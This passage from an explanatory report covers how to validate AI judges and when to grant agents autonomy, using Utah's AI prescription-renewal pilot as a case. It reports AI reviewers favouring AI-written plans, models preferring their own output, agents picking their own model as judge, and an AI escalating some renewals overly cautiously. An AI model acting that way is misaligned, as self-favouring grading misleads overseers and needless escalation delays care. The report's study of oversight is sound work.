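| Four physicists, on average | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The AI reviewers scored the human plans much as the physicists did, but scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the physicists did. They preferred the AI plans on all eight projects, while the physicists preferred the human plan on five. Both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans their highest average score, so bias toward their own brands doesn't explain the preference.

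The researchers call this a pro-AI bias, and the scores on individual criteria support them. The AI reviewers' gap was about 1.2 points for clear structure and for listing resources, which are easy to produce without understanding the project, but only 0.6 to 0.75 points for whether the methods suited the goal and whether the timetable was feasible. A refund plan could likewise earn a high mark for its neat layout. Still, the scores show only that the two kinds of reviewer disagree. The physicists often disagreed among themselves and could be the ones who were wrong.

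Epoch AI, a research group, used a firmer standard for comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded models by hand on tasks from its own research and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Blinding is also less effective with AI reviewers. The physicists correctly identified 72% of the human plans and 79% of the AI ones. Both AI reviewers identified the source of all 32 plans, mostly from clues the physicists also mentioned, such as round-number timelines in the AI plans and specific citations in the human ones. Asking a model to score the plans before guessing who wrote them did not change the gap. Removing names from the plans is therefore not enough. Evaluators could try using software to rewrite every plan in one style, as Brodeur and colleagues did for their human raters, but if a language model does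 the rewriting, all the plans might look AI-written.

Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when researchers asked agents to design an evaluation system, the agents tended to choose their own model as judge. If a company has a coding agent build its pilot, the company should choose the judge.

### Judging proposals that nobody has carried out

LLM judges do worst where there is no fact to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the researchers' preferences, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with 77%.

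With 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 matches, and random guessing would get at least that many about 4% of the time. Since Fable 5 was the best of several models, the evidence that it beat chance is weak. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). A score a few points below 50% on so few pairs may be bad luck, but a company still can't assume a newer model will be a better judge.

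Human preferences are the standard here, so a model would lose points for disagreeing with them even when it was right. Where results are available, they are a better standard than an expert's preference, and *TasteVal* (2026) uses them to score research judgment. A model designs a series of experiments, a separate agent runs them, and the score depends on how far the model gets with a fixed amount of computing. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each task to do equally well, although the margin of error is wide. Designing experiments with feedback is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other.

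### Validating a judge before relying on it

A refund desk that wants an LLM judge to grade its agent's plans should first find out what mistakes the judge makes. Experts grade a sample of plans without seeing the judge's grades. At least two of them grade some of the same plans, because how often they agree with each other limits how often the judge can be expected to agree with them. Evaluators can use one half of the sample to adjust the judge's instructions, but they have to measure its accuracy on the other half.

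Overall agreement can make a judge that passes everything look better than it is, as it did for the refund agent that approved every request. For each author, evaluators should count separately the good plans and the bad plans that the judge passes. In this invented example, the agent and the employees write equally good plans.

| | Agent's plans | Employees' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans, according to the experts | 80% | 80% |
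| Share of good plans that the judge passes | 95% | 85% |
| Share of bad plans that the judge passes | 30% | 10% |
| Share of all plans that the judge passes | 82% | 70% |

The judge's leniency creates a 12-point lead for the agent out of nothing. Once evaluators know the error rates, they can correct for them:

q = (r − f) / (s − f),

where q is the true share of good plans, r is the share that the judge passes, s is the share of good plans that it passes, and f is the share of bad plans that it passes. For the agent this gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%, and for the employees (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 80%. The correction works only if the error rates are accurate, and a sample of 100 plans might contain only 20 bad ones. Evaluators should therefore add more plans that they suspect are bad, and calculate the two error rates separately so that the extra ones don't distort the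 result.

Evaluators can also test a judge by making a good plan worse on purpose. If they delete the eligibility check from a good refund plan, the verdict should change from pass to fail. A judge that misses the deletion is no use for refunds, however well it does on average. Changes that shouldn't affect the verdict are equally useful tests, such as lengthening a plan without adding anything, rewriting an employee's plan in the agent's style, or swapping the order of two plans that the judge is comparing. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each pair in both orders, and counted a preference only if it chose the same plan both times.

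A judge that agrees with experts may still be wrong, because the experts may make the same mistakes. In Balepur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o matched people's preferences 67% to 69% of the time, but picked the plan that helped them only 56% to 59% of the time. Validating it against preferences would therefore have overstated how well it judged plans. A refund desk can compare the judge's grades with outcomes, namely reversed payments, upheld complaints and customers who had to write in again.

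## How much evidence is enough to grant autonomy?

Even when a pilot's grades are trustworthy, someone has to decide whether there are enough of them to grant autonomy. Waiting uses up reviewers' time, while moving too early exposes people to unchecked mistakes. Utah has faced this decision publicly since January 2026, when it began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression.

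A patient proves their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The law normally reserves renewals for licensed people, but Utah's Office of AI Policy can suspend such rules for a limited trial.

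### The terms of the pilot

Utah officials and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out three phases for the pilot.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
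| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

News reports differ on these numbers. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions per category, which would mean far more review.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with the AI. In Phase 2, Doctronic must also measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But the contract sets no pass mark for any of these measures, so an agreement rate of 80% would not breach it.

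Doctronic's proposal relied on an earlier study, co-written by both of the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%, so the plans evidently matched in many visits where the diagnoses differed. The study also covered urgent care, not prescription renewals. A state spokesperson nevertheless told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, apparently referring to the same data.

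### Results from the first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

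For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply the following.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the physician agreed on 848 requests (655 + 193), or about 85%, with a kappa of 0.61. In 65 cases, about 6.5% of the total, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first. These are a quarter of the 258 cases in which the physician wanted more information. That quarter is more informative than the 91% for deciding whether to remove the physician, because the physician would no longer catch these cases.

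A request for more information is not the same as a harmful renewal, though. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. By that measure, the 6.5% falls to about 2.2%. But the 97% overstates agreement, because no second physician checked the 91% that the first had approved for mistakes.

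The reports define the 69% slightly differently. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces wording that makes it a share of physician *reviews*, whereas TechTarget describes it as a share of cases. If some escalations had more than one review, the 85% would be slightly off. More seriously, none of these three accounts gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in phase 1, so if the state kept to the contract, the figures cover no more than 250 patients.

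The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were reviewing the AI's recommendation, so they were likely to defer to it. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician wouldn't know about it, and the two would agree. Independent physicians reading the same transcripts would miss the same information. To catch these omissions, a physician who hadn't seen the AI's questions would have to interview some of the patients separately.

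### The medical board's objections

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

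The state declined the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, and promises that the pilot will enter phase 2 only after showing "consistent safety" in phase 1. The state can also change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The reply answers the call for immediate suspension quite well, but doesn't specify what would count as consistent safety.

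The American College of Physicians raised the objection most relevant to later phases, that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The board's concern about assessment also has some support from the Utah Office of AI Policy. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledges that a record of dispensed drugs lacks recent laboratory results and notes from other doctors, and that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The office decided to encourage patients to share their full records, but not to require it.

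Their main argument was that ordinary renewals are no better informed. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. It is fair to judge the AI against ordinary renewals, since an AI that makes a mistake in 1% of renewals would be an improvement if doctors make mistakes in 3%. But the pilot has no comparison group, so nobody knows the doctors' rate. Utah could estimate it using the MYCIN study's method, by mixing a few hundred ordinary renewals with the AI's and hiding which were which.

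The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That would be reassuring if two physicians had independently reviewed a random set of cases. If the second physician saw only disputed renewals, as Fierce Healthcare describes, the pilot's reviews can't provide that comparison.

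In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. By October, the programme had added pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's permission goes further than Doctronic's because its AI may issue initial prescriptions, including for acne, in a three-stage pilot (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

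Doctronic's 12-month contract ran to late October 2026 and could be extended once. By early December, there was no public information on whether the state had extended it, whether the pilot had left phase 1, or what the independent evaluation had found. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now calls for companies to publish a pilot's current phase and the dates it changed phases, which should make such questions easier to answer.

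### What a clean record can establish

About three months into the pilot, the state reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic had rated every reported disagreement between the AI and its physicians as somewhere between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". If this continues through all 250 patients, how low must the true rate of serious failures be?

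If an agent fails seriously with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24% after 1,250. If any failures are found, the numerator is larger than 3.

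| Serious failures found | Upper bound | After 250 cases | After 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 0.50% |

The true failure rate may well be far below the bound, but 1,250 renewals are too few to show that. If the system renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, having had no serious failures in those 1,250 would still be compatible with up to 240 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a failure affects the patient, and on how many serious failures the same patients would have suffered in ordinary care or by running out of medicine.

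In phase 1, a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so an absence of harmed patients shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. To assess the AI alone, evaluators have to count the serious errors in its recommendations, including those that the physician corrected. They will miss some of these errors, and if they notice only 80%, the bound after 250 cases rises from 1.2% to 3/(250 × 0.8), or 1.5%.

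Phase 2 is the first test in which the AI's decisions take effect, but harm from a 90-day renewal may take months to appear. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes only if it becomes aware of them, and a patient who ends up in hospital might never mention the chatbot.

### How precise is an agreement rate?

Agreement rates need a range too. A good choice is the Wilson interval, which, unlike the simplest formula, still gives a sensible range when agreement is close to 100%:

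(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of cases, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If Utah's figures came from exactly 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and physicians would have agreed with 164.

| Measure | Observed | 95% interval, assuming 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recommended renewals | 164 of 180, 91% | 86% to 94% |
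| Overall agreement | 212 of 250, 85% | 80% to 89% |
| AI would renew, physician wants more information | 16 of 250, 6.4% | 4% to 10% |

The ranges would be wider with fewer cases. The last row matters most for phase 2, and the upper end of its range is two and a half times the lower end.

Doctronic's earlier 99.2% has a much narrower interval, from 98.0% to 99.7%, and the renewal figures fall far outside it. The interval was correct for how often treatment plans would match in similar urgent-care visits under the same definition of a match, but it can't be used to predict results on a different task. A company would make that mistake if it granted its agent autonomy over refunds because of a precise score on order tracking.

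Utah's agreement with Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, does have numerical pass marks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic would miss the first mark on any of its figures (85%, 91% or 97%), although the two companies may count agreement differently.

A pass mark is clearer than a promise of consistent safety, but whether an AI passes depends partly on chance. Agreement on "more than 98%" of 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. An AI that would agree with physicians 97% of the time in the long run has a 13% chance of passing, and one that would agree 99% of the time has an 11% chance of failing. To be 95% confident that the true rate was above 98%, the state could allow at most one disagreement, and most AIs with a true rate of 99% would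 then fail. The solution is to review more cases, as Legion's second stage does. An AI with a true rate of 98% would have less than a 1% chance of passing that stage, but the 1,000 prescriptions would already have gone out before the result was known.

A pass mark of 98% may also be higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. Second reviewers in the Doctronic pilot often disagreed with the first, so two independent physicians might well differ on more than 2% of renewals. If so, an AI could pass mainly because its reviewers defer to it.

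### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These calculations all assume that cases are independent, that they resemble future cases, and that the system doesn't change. None of these assumptions holds completely in Utah.

**Some cases are related.** Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the chatbot misses a patient's kidney disease once, it may miss it each time. A common correction divides the number of cases by

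1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar one patient's cases are. If 250 renewals came from 125 patients with two each, and ρ were 0.5, they would be worth only about 167 independent cases, and the upper bound would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. The contract's phases sensibly count patients and not renewals, and public reports should do so too.

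**Severe harm may be concentrated in a few drugs.** The list of 192 ranges from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner. If patients requested every drug equally often, phase 1 would include an average of only 1.3 patients per drug, and about 52 drugs wouldn't come up. Actual requests are uneven, so common drugs would be tested many times and more of the rare ones wouldn't be tested at all. An error that affected every renewal of one untested drug would not appear in the results. Adding more renewals of blood-pressure pills to the sample would lower the overall bound without testing that drug.

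**The system changes.** Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That would help patients, but escalating less would probably also lead it to renew some prescriptions that physicians would have questioned. The contract provides for regular updates and does not restart the count of 250 after each one. If the AI changed after 150 patients, the new version would have been tested on only 100, and its upper bound would be 3%. In a commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford describes a related danger, "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

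Evaluators probably need to repeat the whole evaluation when the chatbot gets a new underlying model, but they don't need to repeat any of it after correcting a spelling in the greeting. For changes in between, they can rerun the archived cases to see which decisions changed, and then have physicians review new live cases of those kinds.

### One threshold or several

Doctronic's phases apply to all its drugs together, so each phase needs only a single count of cases, which is easy to explain, hard to manipulate, and quick to reach a useful size. Dividing 250 cases among five groups would leave 50 in each, and a group with no errors in 50 cases would still have an upper bound of 6% on its error rate.

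But a single threshold treats an unnecessary vitamin and an unsafe blood thinner as equal errors. Utah's officials moved away from this after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs. In the *Policy Memorandum*, they proposed different rules by risk:

- Remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list altogether.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits.
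- Never let the AI renew a short course of steroids by itself.
- Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone, and a visit at day 90.

These safeguards are sensible, though they are hard to reconcile with the same memo's statement that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. They set procedures, but the memo does not specify how many blood thinner renewals the AI must complete without error before a physician stops checking them.

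A refund desk could set such numbers by dividing 3 by the failure rate it can tolerate for each kind of action. The rates below are invented.

| Action | Tolerated rate of serious failure | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a routine reply | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Refund of up to $50 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Refund of $50 to $500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Refund above $500 | A person always approves | None |

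The agent would qualify to send replies within days or weeks, long before it could issue large refunds. If the desk receives 200 requests a week and 20 are for $50 to $500, collecting 3,000 clean cases in that range would take almost three years. Evidence often accumulates most slowly for the actions where a company needs it most. Simulated cases can reveal faults sooner, but the company can't simply add them to the count, because they may be easier than real ones. It can instead limit the damage, for instance by capping the agent's total payments per day or delaying each payment by an hour so that someone can cancel it.

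Using several thresholds also gives an agent several chances to pass by luck. If an agent is just bad enough that it should fail on five kinds of action, and each test wrongly passes it 5% of the time, it has about a 23% chance of passing at least one. Reducing the risk to 1% per test requires more cases, because the bound for a clean record becomes 4.6/n instead of 3/n. The same problem arises if a company checks the results every month and promotes the agent the first time they look good enough. The company should fix the number of cases before it starts, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

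For a company with few cases, two or three groups based on severity are probably the best compromise, because splitting a small pilot into 20 categories would leave too little evidence in each.

### When to return an agent to review

A threshold for granting autonomy is incomplete without one for withdrawing it. Utah or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't set a number of errors that would automatically bring physicians back. Officials would have to make that decision under pressure, after something had gone wrong. An organisation can avoid this by writing down its triggers beforehand.

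| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious failure | Stop that kind of action immediately until someone finds the cause |
| Too many minor errors in recent checks | Require approval again for that kind of action |
| A new model, prompt, tool or policy | Review the affected cases before they take effect |
| New kinds of request, or a sudden change in how many the agent escalates | Review those cases until there is enough evidence on them |
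| Late reports or missed checks | Require approval until monitoring resumes |

One serious failure is a reason to stop, even though it doesn't prove that the failure rate is too high. The same fault may already be affecting other people, and a short pause usually does little harm. When a pause could be harmful, such as when a patient is about to run out of blood-pressure medicine, physicians have to be ready to take over the renewals.

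Without a numerical limit on minor errors, an agent will move in and out of review by chance. Suppose a refund desk tolerates an error rate of 2% and checks 200 recent decisions at a time, so it expects about four errors per check. If it sends the agent back to review at nine or more errors, an agent with a 2% error rate will be sent back wrongly about once in every 50 checks. If the rate has risen to 6%, a single check has an 85% chance of catching the increase.

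Reviewers can respond to errors only as quickly as their checks find them. In Doctronic's phase 3, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, or 50 to 100 cases if there were 1,000 renewals. If 1% of renewals contained a serious error, there would be about ten such errors a month, but the chance of finding at least one would be only 39% with 50 reviews and 63% with 100. Physicians could do better with the same amount of work by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and only a few vitamin renewals, as long as they adjust for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate.

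Pharmacists can flag problems faster. They can send any of the AI's renewals back to a physician, and from phase 2 onward the contract requires Doctronic to track how often they do. A jump in returns for one drug could trigger a review within days.

An agent should lose autonomy quickly, and the decision should not depend on people who benefit from that autonomy. Weber and Taneja's system meets both conditions because it withdraws autonomy without waiting for a signature. Regaining autonomy should take longer. After developers fix a fault, the agent needs to handle new cases of the kind it got wrong without error, because it had the fault throughout its earlier record.
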